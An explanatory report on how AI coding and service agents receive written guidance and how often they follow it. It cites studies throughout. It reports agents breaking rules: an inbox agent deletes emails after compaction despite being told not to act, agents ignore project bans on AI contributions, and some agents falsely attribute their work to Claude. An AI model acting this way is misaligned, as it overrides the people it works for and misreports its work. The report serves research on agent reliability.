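# The reliability of written instructions for AI agents

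## What is written guidance for an agent, and how does the agent receive it?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as reading a file or running a command. A program called the harness carries out the action and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses and define an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness runs the loop, supplies the tools, determines which actions need a person's permission and assembles the text that the model receives. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google are harnesses for programming.

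Within a session, the model works only from the text that the harness sends it. The most it can take in at once is its context window, measured in tokens, or fragments of words. Anthropic lists a window of one million tokens for most of its recent models. Any instructions must fit in that window along with file contents, command output and the conversation.

Written guidance enters the context window in several forms. The system prompt opens every request and covers the agent's role, tone and working habits. The harness's vendor writes most of it. A context file is a plain-text file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that developers keep next to their code and the harness loads automatically. A skill holds the steps of one procedure, such as a release checklist. The model receives only the skill's name and a short description until a person or the model itself requests the rest. Agents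 outside programming, such as one that handles refunds for an airline, work from a policy document that states what the agent may grant and under which conditions. This document is often part of the system prompt.

This section uses the rule "use pnpm, never npm" to trace how guidance reaches an agent. Both programs install the code libraries a JavaScript project needs, but they record the installed versions in different files, so a team that uses pnpm does not want an agent running npm. The example is realistic. OpenAI's sample context file has a line preferring pnpm, and Anthropic's documentation uses almost the same sentence as an example of what a user might ask Claude to remember.

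### Finding the file and merging it with others

The developer might put the rule in an AGENTS.md file in the project's top folder. When a session starts, the harness looks for file names it recognises. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex first reads a global file from the user's home directory. It then goes through the folders from the project's root down to the one where the user started it, takes at most one file from each and joins the texts in that order. Claude Code also joins files from the top of the directory tree down, but it looks for CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic, by default it reads AGENTS.md only where it finds no CLAUDE.md. The table adds the July 2026 versions of four products from the source-code study.

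| Product | File names | Several files at once | Files in subfolders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | AGENTS.md, or AGENTS.override.md in its place | Joins them, root first, up to 32 KiB | Ignores those below the starting folder |
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md, otherwise AGENTS.md | Joins them, root first | Loads one when the agent opens a file in that subfolder |
| Gemini CLI | GEMINI.md | Merges global, extension and project files, if the user trusts the folder | Adds them through tool output as the agent works |
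| Mistral Vibe | AGENTS.md | Uses the user's file and the project's | Adds one when the agent reads a file beneath it |
| OpenCode | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or CONTEXT.md | Keeps the first file name it finds | Adds one when the agent reads a file beneath it |
| Hermes | .hermes.md, AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or .cursorrules | Keeps the first it finds | Appends them to tool results |

If a repository's AGENTS.md contains the pnpm rule but its CLAUDE.md omits it, Codex therefore receives the rule and Claude Code, by default, does not.

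The rule can fail to reach the model in many other ways. If a developer adds a CLAUDE.local.md for private notes, Claude Code stops reading the team's AGENTS.md on that machine. If a CLAUDE.md only tells the model to read AGENTS.md, the rule arrives only if the model decides to open that file. Codex stops adding files at 32 KiB, and since it starts from the root, it is most likely to leave out the files nearest to the work, even though they were meant to take precedence. Claude Code loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md once the agent reads or edits a file in that subfolder, so an agent that runs an installation there before opening anything has not received the rule. Hermes scans context files for signs of prompt injection (text that an attacker plants to redirect the agent) and blocks the whole file on a match, including the pnpm line. If a user types the rule into the chat and asks Claude to remember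 it, Claude saves it in its own notes, which stay on that one machine.

Joining files also doesn't resolve conflicts between them. In an ordinary configuration file, a later setting replaces an earlier one, but when instruction files are joined, both conflicting instructions stay in the input. OpenAI writes that nearer files override more distant ones because they come later in the combined text, and Barbaste and colleagues point out that this precedence depends only on position. Anthropic warns that when two files conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

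### From the sentence to a command

Claude Code inserts the joined text as a user message after the system prompt, while Gemini CLI includes its context files in the system prompt. In both cases the pnpm rule appears alongside instructions that the project's developers did not write, and those instructions change. Codex fetches a separate system prompt for each model from OpenAI's servers, so the text around the rule can change without the user installing anything. Between April and July 2026, Mistral Vibe's prompt changed from a ban on committing code (saving changes into the project's history) to instructions for doing so.

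Now the task requires a date library. The model generates a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, in this case the shell and `pnpm add date-fns`. It produces this text token by token, and the probability of each token depends on everything in the window. The sentence in the context file makes "pnpm" more likely when the model reaches the name of the package manager. A README that recommends `npm install`, an npm command from earlier in the session, or patterns learned in training can make "npm" more likely instead. If the model writes `npm install date-fns`, the harness receives a well-formed command, and nothing compares it with the sentence unless somebody has set up a separate check in software.

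Written guidance is advice, in that it changes what the model is likely to do but does not block any action, even when the text says an action will be blocked. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that prompt text is "a behavioral wish, not a mechanism". For example, the description of OpenCode's edit tool warns the model that the tool will return an error if the agent edits a file it has not read, but they looked for this check in the source code and found none.

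Anthropic's documentation describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance, especially with vague or conflicting instructions. *Steering Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, calls a written instruction "the wrong tool" for a prohibition that has to hold every time. It says Claude obeys such a rule most of the time but can fail in long sessions, in ambiguous situations or after a prompt injection. Anthropic does not give a figure for how often Claude obeys. OpenAI calls its files guidance and does not claim that Codex enforces them, but its page on AGENTS.md has no comparable warning. The page's sample file for a payments team even lists a ban on rotating API keys without notifying the security channel directly below a line about which test command to use.

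### What happens to the rule in a long session

A session that runs for hours fills the window. The harness then has a model summarise the work so far, discards the older history and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Seven of the eleven products in the source-code study do it automatically at a threshold. Gemini CLI compacts when the history passes half of the model's limit. Claude Code, in the March 2026 code that the study used, compacts within about 13,000 tokens of the end of the window. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) records that Codex, after compacting, shows users a warning that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

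Whether the pnpm rule survives compaction depends on where it came from. Claude Code rereads the root CLAUDE.md from disk after each compaction, so a rule in that file returns word for word. Codex also restores its initial context, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), which examined its source code. A rule in a subfolder's file is less safe. Claude Code summarizes it with the rest of the conversation and doesn't reload the file until the agent next accesses a file in that subfolder, so Anthropic advises moving any rule that must persist to the root file. A rule that the user only typed into the conversation persists only if the summary includes it.

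Summaries don't reliably preserve rules. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of those sessions.

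The rule survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent broke it and deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary had lost the rule (about 37%), and in 2 of the 25 whose summary had kept it. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the total number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. One possible reason some violations remained is that a summary can also change the task. In one session that the paper reproduces, "suggest deletions" had become deleting promotional mail and spam.

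In wider tests by Wang and colleagues, summarisers kept 17% of such rules on average. Most of the summarisers ran on open-weight models, and the rules came from the conversation, so the figure is weak evidence about a root context file that the harness reloads, but it is relevant to anything users add during a session. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined real coding sessions and found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work (such as "Use pnpm, never npm") and what to leave alone around six times more often than specifications of what to build.

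### What developers write in context files

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of the files, covering 2,303 of them for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot from 1,925 public repositories. Most were short, with a median length of 485 words for Claude Code, 535 for Copilot and about 336 for Codex. Two people sorted a random sample of 332 files by content into sixteen categories, allowing several per file, and a third settled their disagreements.

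Testing procedures were the most common topic, appearing in 75.9% of the 332 files sampled. Next came implementation details such as code style (70.8%), architecture (68.1%), development process (65.1%, mostly version control), build and run commands (63.0%), and a general overview of the system (59.0%). Security appeared in 14.8% of the files and performance in 14.5%. Sampling error is at most about five percentage points either way, far too small to explain the gap between these two topics and the others.

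Much of this is description. An account of the architecture may help or mislead an agent, but compliance is only at issue for lines that tell the agent to do something or refrain from it. The percentages do not separate descriptions from instructions, since they show how many files cover a topic, not how many rules each file contains. The sample also includes only files from the root folders of public repositories with at least five stars where agents already contributed code. Files inside companies could well devote more space to security.

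### Compliance and task success

Two measures recur in the research on such rules, and they answer different questions.

The compliance rate is the number of times the agent followed a rule divided by the number of times the rule applied. The rate for the pnpm rule excludes sessions in which the agent installs nothing, because counting them as compliant would inflate it. The task success rate is the share of tasks whose result passes the tests, whether or not the agent followed the rules.

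If an agent is told to use pnpm on a test machine without it, following the rule can make the agent fail. In 100 tasks that each need one new library, the agent might insist on pnpm in 90 and fail, then use npm in the other 10 and pass. Compliance would be 90% and task success 10%. If compaction dropped the rule before the installation, the agent might use npm in 80 tasks and pass only those, which would lower compliance to 20% and raise task success to 80%. On a machine with pnpm installed, the two rates might well rise together, so neither can be used to measure the other.

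Salle and colleagues observed the effect that the invented numbers exaggerate. They used two tasks from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent must rebuild a command-line program from a runnable copy and its documentation. The task prompt tells the agent not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write its own implementation. A second model checked which of these rules remained in the summaries. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Yet forcing compaction early and often, rather than allowing it rarely, hardly changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agent could recover its progress from its files on disk, but the rules existed only in the context. A team that watched only the scores would not have noticed that the rules were disappearing. The summaries don't show whether the agent followed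 the rules. An agent may keep following a rule it no longer sees, and the two inbox sessions with an intact summary show that it may also break one it does see.

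## How often do coding agents follow a written rule?

A rule can have no effect even when the model receives it word for word. Most direct measurements of how often this happens date from 2026, with compliance rates ranging from 0% to above 90%. The range is wide partly because agents follow some rules far more often than others, and partly because researchers counted different things.

### One trivial rule in 1,650 sessions

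McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether Claude Code would follow a simple, unambiguous rule in 1,650 separate sessions, each on one of two web projects. CLAUDE.md told it to begin the body of every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly because an internal audit system needed the marker. After each session, a script parsed the code and checked every new or changed function for the comment. Across all sessions, it checked 16,050 functions.

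A comment doesn't affect how a program runs, so following this rule can't break the code. Agents also don't add this comment unprompted. In 200 sessions that McMillan ran without CLAUDE.md, the agent wrote 1,669 functions and added the comment to none of them. Any such comment in the other sessions was therefore a response to the file.

The main part of the experiment was 1,150 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the smaller project, a popular website template. These sessions tested four features of context files that developers often worry about. The agent marked about 63% of its functions, based on McMillan's counts for each task.

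| What McMillan varied | Versions | Functions with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Place of the rule in a 250-line file | Line 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with two subfolder files as well | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Instruction in AGENTS.md against such comments | Absent; present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

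None of these differences is statistically distinguishable from chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. That alone is weak evidence of no effect, because an experiment can be too small to detect one. McMillan has stronger evidence that file length and the conflicting instruction have no effect. It comes from Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect", and which favour no effect by about ten to one for length and nineteen to one for the conflict. The place of the rule and the number of files lack this support. For those two, the experiment can exclude effects larger than about six percentage points, but not smaller ones.

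Anthropic tells users that Claude follows instructions more consistently when they are more specific and concise. McMillan's rule was both, but the agent still didn't follow it for more than a third of functions. Surrounding the rule with twenty times as much text made no detectable difference. However, the longest file tested had 500 lines, and some instruction files have several thousand.

Compliance depended far more on the task than on the file. It was 84.4% when the agent built a button component, 82.6% when it added a small status page for machines to query, 72.7% for a login system, and 71.3% for an analytics dashboard. It fell to 45.1% when the agent had to rework an existing sidebar, the only task that consisted mainly of changing old code. McMillan does not conclude that agents follow rules less often when they edit, because the sidebar and dashboard tasks differ in many other ways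 and there was no second editing task to compare.

The rate also varied by model and project. With the same file and the same version of Claude Code, Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, marked 54.9% of functions, while Sonnet 4.6 marked 67.7%. Sonnet's rate fell to 56.7% on the second project, a larger analytics application.

Opus 4.7's apparent improvement, to 82.0%, is hard to interpret. The model needed a newer version of Claude Code, which turns on adaptive thinking (extra reasoning before the model answers) by default. The figure also excludes 11 of the 50 sessions, in which Opus 4.7 replied with a question and wrote no code. Almost all of its unanswered tasks, here and in its other sessions, were the login system and the sidebar, so the 82.0% leaves out some of the work on which Sonnet had complied least.

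### The decline within a session

In McMillan's study, the agent marked its early functions more often than its later ones. Each additional function in a session was associated with 5.6% lower odds of compliance. McMillan had not planned to test this and treats the finding as exploratory, but the decline appeared again on the second project and with Opus 4.6.

A 5.6% fall in the odds is smaller than a fall of 5.6 percentage points. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a compliance rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Each further function multiplies the odds by 0.944, so after ten the odds are about 2.25 to 1 and the compliance rate is about 69%. After twenty, the rate would be about 56%.

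No real session follows that smooth curve. The three larger tasks, with 15 to 18 functions per session on average, each had their own pattern:

- In the login task, compliance fell early and then recovered, so there was no overall trend.
- In the sidebar task the odds ratio was 0.955, close to the average, though the path was uneven.
- In the dashboard task it was 0.831, steep enough to take an 80% rate down to about 39% over ten functions.

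Some of the apparent recovery late in sessions came from a change in the kind of code the agent was writing. In the dashboard task, the share of functions it marked in component files (reusable pieces of the page) fell from 98% among the first three functions it wrote to 66% among the fourth to fifteenth and 14% among the sixteenth to twenty-third. The share in page and layout files stayed high throughout, and these functions made up more of the total late in a session.

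The agent still followed the rule some of the time after first breaking it. In sessions with at least one unmarked function, the first omission typically came at the fourth function, and the agent then marked 55% of the rest. An early omission could mean that the rule never had much effect in that session, and a later one could mean that its effect weakened, but McMillan's data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

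The results look worse than 63% if the rule has to hold everywhere. McMillan found at least one unmarked function in 756 of the 1,150 main sessions. The two small tasks produced only 82 unmarked functions in total, so they account for at most 82 of those sessions. The agent therefore broke the one-line rule in at least 674 of the 690 sessions on the larger tasks, or about 98%.

These sessions all began with a single prompt and ran without further human input. In ordinary use, people interrupt and correct the agent, and the harness may compact the conversation, so the decline could be milder or steeper.

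### The same marker on newer models

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, repeated the marker test in Python on models including Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They used 86 tasks from ten repositories that already had context files, and added the rule as the last line of each file. They were mainly interested in the rule's wording, so they used four versions that require the same thing. Each agent attempted every task three times per version.

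| Wording of the rule | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the comment to every function you add or modify | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| The same, with the reason for it | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| If you add or modify a function, add the comment | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Never add or modify a function without the comment | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

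Here, a session counted as compliant only if every function the agent touched carried the marker. This standard is stricter than McMillan's, but it is easy to meet when the agent touches few functions. The scores can't show whether Opus 5 follows rules better than Opus 4.6, because the language, the tasks and the way compliance was counted all changed.

Comparisons within the table are safer. Turning a direct instruction into an "if" sentence lowered compliance by 14 percentage points with Opus 5 and 36 with Sonnet 5. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that the agent must first judge whether the condition applies, which gives it another chance to overlook the rule. Turning the direct instruction into a "never" sentence lowered Sonnet 5's compliance from 71.6% to 17.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant for Opus 5. Giving a reason made no difference with Opus 5, lowered compliance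 with Sonnet 5 and raised it with gpt-oss-120b. A team whose members use different agents therefore can't assume that wording that works for one will work for the others.

Each style was represented by one sentence, so some of these gaps may come from the wording of that sentence rather than the style. It is also unclear why the two open-weight models had near-zero rates. Both ran on a different harness, qwen-code, so the models may have ignored the rules or the harness may have presented them badly.

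*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested even newer agents: Claude Code with Opus 5.5, Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. All four were given the same 278-word rules file. The experiment measured finished work and forbidden actions, not compliance with each rule, but it shows why a compliance rate can be hard to define. One rule told agents to add idempotency keys, which stop a system from processing the same request twice. Another told them to do exactly what the task required, and the tasks did not require the keys. Codex added the keys and the other three agents left them out. Each agent followed one of the two rules, so a scorer would have to decide which rule counted.

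### Rules an agent would have followed anyway

No agent writes the marker unprompted, so its presence shows that the agent followed the rule. Few real rules have this advantage. For example, if a context file requires descriptive variable names, most agents would use them anyway, and every such case looks like compliance.

In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this effect. They gave 12 models 60 multi-turn programming jobs. Each job came with 25 to 35 rules, spread over the system prompt, project files, tool and skill descriptions, and the user's messages. They also ran tasks with a rule withheld to see what the models did by default. People assigned the label where those runs left no usable evidence.

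The 12 models followed between 72.1% (StepFun 3.5) and 85.9% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the rules that applied. They followed between 66.1% and 78.6% of the rules that went against the default. Every model scored lower on these rules than it did overall, by 5.8 points on average. The overall score includes these rules, which supplied just over half of all the verdicts, so the gap between them and the remaining rules is larger, at around 12 points.

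These rates depend heavily on another model's judgement, since GPT-5.2 was involved in about 87% of the verdicts. The researchers chose the 60 jobs partly for how well the jobs separated stronger from weaker models in early trials, so a random set could give different rates. The drop in compliance with rules that go against the default is more reliable than any single score, because it appeared in every model and in a stricter analysis of cases that all the models had completed.

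The lower range is the relevant one for a team deciding what to write down, because a rule in a context file is useful mainly when the agent would otherwise do something else. There is evidence that context files change such choices. In the ETH Zurich study *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, agents used a tool far more often when the context file named it.

### Rules in working repositories

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) looked at what agents had already done in public projects. They took context files from the collection that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues had surveyed and matched each version to the commits agents made while it was in force. A language model extracted the instructions, and a second wrote a small program to check each instruction. This produced 18,594 checks of 2,053 instructions.

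On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. But they followed 54.4% of the instructions every time, never followed 37.3%, and followed only the remaining 8.3% some of the time. This split is partly an artefact, because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one commit and could therefore only be followed 0% or 100% of the time. Even among instructions that applied to at least five commits, though, agents followed 86% either every time or never.

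McMillan's agent followed one rule intermittently, whereas in these repositories most rules were either consistently followed or consistently ignored. If this pattern is real, a developer could find the lines an agent is ignoring with a short check of recent commits, but would learn very little from the average compliance rate across the file.

The checks are a serious weakness of the study. When one of the researchers inspected 94 of the checking programs, only 71.3% implemented their instruction correctly. Many of the faulty ones treated an example in the context file as a requirement, which makes agents look less compliant than they were. Others counted an agent as compliant whenever they found no evidence of a violation, which makes agents look more compliant. Both kinds of error could also push an instruction's measured compliance towards 0% or 100%, so they may have exaggerated the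 split. The study also had no control runs without the context files, so it doesn't show which instructions changed the agents' behaviour.

Voria and colleagues also could not test every kind of instruction. They had to exclude instructions whose compliance can't be checked from the files, such as running the linter (a program that checks code style) before finishing. Security instructions were hard to turn into programs and rarely applied to a commit, and only 18 of them are in the results.

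Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, recorded what agents did as well as what they delivered. They turned the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects into 823 rules with automatic checks, then had four models do 500 tasks on two harnesses. One of Django's rules, for example, requires a particular kind of test statement for true-or-false values. In one run, an agent broke this rule by using another kind, but its patch still passed every test.

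Agents violated 43.1% of the rules that applied. Half of the violations happened before the agents packaged the final result, for instance in how they ran tests, and a reviewer who saw only the finished code would have missed these. The same agents solved between 75% and 94% of the tasks, so the violations mostly did not come from an inability to write working code.

### Rules the agent has to look up

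The projects that Dang and colleagues used keep most of their rules in ordinary documentation, which no harness loads. The prompt gave the agents the documentation's address and told them to consult it before starting, but they searched for the rules in only 28.9% of runs. When the researchers instead collected the rules in one local file and told the agents to read it, compliance rose by 8.75 points on average, so difficulty in finding the rules explains only a small part of the failures.

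Coding agents hardly ever look for a project's rules on AI contributions unless someone tells them to. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied projects that have such rules. Some projects ban AI contributions, while others require contributors to disclose the use of AI, run certain checks first, or leave a particular step to a person. The rules are often in the contribution guidelines or in the template for a pull request, the form in which a contributor submits changes for review. The researchers gave four agents 106 issues to fix in 49 of these projects' repositories and didn't mention the rules.

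In 347 runs where the harness did not automatically load the relevant policy, the agents opened the file containing it 12 times (3.5%). In 242 of the 248 violations in unprompted runs, the agent had never opened the policy.

Yet some compliance rates were high even without prompting. Codex ran the required checks in 92% of runs with GPT-5.5, but in 4% with GPT-5.3-Codex. Neither model had usually read the policy, so the difference reflects their default behavior, and the 92% is the kind of accidental compliance that Huang and colleagues set out to remove. Disclosure rates ranged from 17% to 40%. No agent declined to contribute to a project that banned AI contributions, and none left a step reserved for humans to a person.

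Yang and colleagues then tried three ways of making the agents aware of the rules. They put a general reminder in AGENTS.md, or quoted the exact rule there, or waited until the agent had broken the rule and told it which clause it had violated. Their introduction credits all three with raising disclosure and verification to high levels. The detailed results favour the last one:

- **Required checks.** The reminder and the quotation changed almost nothing. Feedback brought compliance to between 90% and 100%, depending on the agent.
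- **Disclosure.** The quotation raised the rate to between 60% and 77% for three agents, while OpenCode with DeepSeek stayed at 20%. Feedback brought it to between 55% and 97%.
- **Bans.** With the ban quoted, GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs and the other agents never did. After feedback, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its work in 7 of 30 cases. GPT-5.5 withdrew none of its 30.

Some of the disclosure violations came from runs in which GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek credited the work to Claude. The researchers counted these as violations because the statement was false. This is one reason feedback helped GPT-5.3-Codex less.

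The study's most useful result is the contrast between adding a step and giving up finished work, though a ban is a special case because the prompt tells the agent to fix an issue and the agent can obey the ban only by refusing. Yang and colleagues suspect that training seldom rewards an agent for stopping, but they did not test this. The samples are also small. Zero refusals in 30 runs is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 11.6%, and the results for leaving a step to a person come from only nine or ten runs per agent.

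### Where "about 80%" comes from

Developers who use Claude Code often repeat that it follows CLAUDE.md about 80% of the time. They usually cite this figure to argue for hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at fixed points regardless of what the model does.

It is hard to find evidence for the 80% figure. *Hooks for the non-negotiables*, a page of advice for Claude Code users, calls it an "empirical number" but says of its origin only that it "floats around" the team and community guides. ShiZhen AI, in *Boost Claude.md Compliance to 100% with 8 Essential Hooks*, attributes the missing 20% to context length, task complexity and random factors, but gives no data for any of them. Anthropic does not give a figure. The 80% is best treated as folklore that may have begun as somebody's impression.

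Some measured rates are close to the 80% that developers repeat. The range in *Harness-IF* includes it, and Tsuchida and colleagues cite another benchmark, OctoBench, with rates of 79.75% to 85.64% for individual instructions. But nothing connects these results to the developers' figure, and other measurements are far from it. In McMillan's experiment, 80% is slightly below the rate on small tasks and nearly double the rate on the sidebar task.

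The folklore also omits what the percentage refers to. A rate of 80% could mean that the agent follows each rule four times out of five, or that it always follows four rules in five and ignores the fifth. The second is closer to what Voria and colleagues observed. Repeating a rule might help in the first case, but in the second the developer would need to identify the ignored rule and enforce it in software.

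Developers often complain in blogs, forums and bug reports about agents that acknowledge a rule and then break it. Some describe adding to their instruction files after every violation, with little improvement. The experiments make these accounts believable. The agent explicitly acknowledged the marker rule in 112 of McMillan's sessions, but still left 28% of the functions in those sessions unmarked. The complaints don't show how often agents break rules, though, because people rarely post about sessions in which the agent complied.

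### The rates side by side

| Study | Rules and agents | One case is | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMillan | One marker; Sonnet 4.6 | A function | 45.1% to 84.4%, by task |
| McMillan | The same sessions | A session with every function marked | 34% |
| Tsuchida and colleagues | One marker; Opus 5 | A session with every function marked | 64.2% to 78.0%, by wording |
| Tsuchida and colleagues | One marker; Sonnet 5 | A session with every function marked | 17.3% to 71.6%, by wording |
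| Huang and colleagues | 256 rules; 12 models | A rule that applied in a run | 72.1% to 85.9%, by model |
| Huang and colleagues | Only rules against the default | A rule that applied in a run | 66.1% to 78.6%, by model |
| Voria and colleagues | 2,053 instructions; Copilot, Claude Code and Codex | An instruction, scored by its share of relevant commits | 59.8% on average |
| Dang and colleagues | 823 project rules; four models | A rule that applied in a run | 51.8% to 63.8%, by model and harness |
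| Yang and colleagues | Required checks, no reminder; four agents | A run | 4% to 92%, by agent |
| Yang and colleagues | Disclosure, no reminder; four agents | A run | 17% to 40%, by agent |
| Yang and colleagues | Bans, no reminder; four agents | A run | 0% |

An average of the last column would be meaningless because the compliance rate depends on how it is counted. In McMillan's 1,150 sessions, for example, the agent marked 63% of all functions. The rate rises to 71% if each of the five tasks counts equally, because the small tasks with high compliance gain weight. The agent marked every function in 34% of sessions.

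Rates from different studies are even less comparable. The marker rates measure the file's effect, because the marker never appeared without the file. The rates for required checks and real commits include things the agents would have done anyway. Some agents had the rule in their input from the start, while others had to find it. A combined rate would also depend on the mix of rules, so adding more bans to the table would lower it even if the agents behaved the same.

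## How often do operations agents keep to a written policy?

A coding agent's work usually goes through tests and a review before it reaches anyone, but an agent that refunds an order, rebooks a passenger or restarts a server changes a live system as soon as it makes the tool call. A policy document is often its only guide to which changes to avoid. In simulations of this work, the best agents of early 2026 completed about 85% of tasks when the policy was short and given to them directly, and under 40% when the rules were spread over hundreds of documents. These figures measure task completion rather than compliance. When researchers compared three agents' actions with the policy, the share of runs without a breach ranged from 36% to 91%.

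### How τ-bench works

Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, released τ-bench in 2024, and much of the later research builds on it. The benchmark simulates an airline and an online shop. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), each task consists of a customer persona, a goal such as moving to an earlier flight, and a database of accounts, orders and available options. A language model plays the customer. The agent under test receives the company's policy and tools that read or change the database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced.

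*PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the tasks of τ-bench's successor into two kinds. In the first, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a ticket that can't be cancelled. The agent should look up the reservation, see that the rule applies, refuse, and leave the database unchanged. If the customer insists and the agent gives in, the cancellation goes through and the run fails. In the second, the policy permits the change, and the agent must make it with the right flight, passenger and payment method.

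The check is objective, but it doesn't show whether an agent failed because it broke a rule or because it misread a date. An agent that refused every request would also pass the first kind of task if only the database were checked.

### One success and four in a row

A service agent handles the same request many times, so its operator needs to know how consistent it is. τ-bench introduced pass^k to measure this, defining it as the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. Pass^k falls as k increases, whereas pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, rises.

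To estimate pass^k, researchers run a task n times and count the successes, c. They then work out what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 runs has a pass^1 of 6/8, or 75%. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising 75% to the fourth power would give 32%, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average, while the formula with C is unbiased. The observed success rate varies around the true one, and taking the fourth power raises the estimate more when the observed rate is too high than it lowers it when the rate is too low.

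Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran each τ-bench task four times. In the shop domain, GPT-5 passed 79% of its attempts and 58% of the tasks all four times (pass^4). If every task had the same 79% chance of success, GPT-5 would have passed only about 39% of them all four times. Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, much as Voria and colleagues found that coding agents ignored certain instructions completely. But pass^4 measures success on the same request repeated four times. If four customers make randomly chosen requests, the chance that all four get the right result is still about 39%.

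### The successors and their scores

In June 2025, Sierra released τ²-bench, which added a telecom company whose customers have their own tools. For example, the agent can't switch on a customer's mobile data and has to talk the customer through it. Sierra says a generator assembles these tasks from small steps that a program can verify. τ³-bench followed in March 2026 with voice calls, a bank and corrections to older tasks.

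| Test | Best reported share of tasks passed | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, shop and telecom, in text | About 85% | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| The same kinds of task, by voice | 67% (April 2026) | grok-voice-think-fast-1.0 |
| Bank, agent searches for the rules | 25.5% (March 2026) | GPT-5.2 |
| Bank, agent receives the documents it needs | 39.7% (March 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 |

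The first two rows come from Sierra. *τ-Voice* reports the same 85% for GPT-5 in text, over 278 tasks. Stanford AIMS's entry for *tau2-bench* in a public database of test results lists the benchmark as saturated, which usually means it no longer separates the leading models well. Saturation doesn't mean agents are ready for use, since an agent at 85% still fails about one task in seven. Results in a single domain can also be lower than the average. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), GPT-5.2 at its default reasoning setting succeeded in only 61.2% of airline runs.

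*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 97 tasks at a bank whose product terms and internal procedures fill 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens in all. This is closer to how large companies store their rules. A task requires 18.6 of these documents and 9.5 tool calls on average. Some tools appear only in the documents, so an agent that misses the right page can't use them. GPT-5.2 had the highest success rate on single attempts, at 25.5%. The highest rate of success on all four of four attempts (pass^4) was 13.4%.

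Search explains only part of the low scores. When Shi and colleagues put only the necessary documents in the context window, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose to 39.7% on a single attempt and 26.8% on all four attempts. When they put in the entire collection, no model scored above about 12%. In a typical mistake, a customer wanted to dispute a charge and raise a credit limit. Under its policy, the bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so the order of the requests matters, but many agents handled them in the order the customer mentioned them.

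In a later post that discusses Claude Opus 4.7, Sierra put the room for improvement at about 63 percentage points, so the best agent had reached about 37%.

### Operating procedures and IT incidents

Standard operating procedures prescribe steps as well as outcomes. *SOPBench* (2025) tests whether agents follow such procedures and constraints when they call tools. It lists 663 tasks in five domains, compared with 165 tasks in two domains for τ-bench. For *SOP-Bench* (2025), a separate project with a similar name, experts wrote procedures based on real industrial ones.

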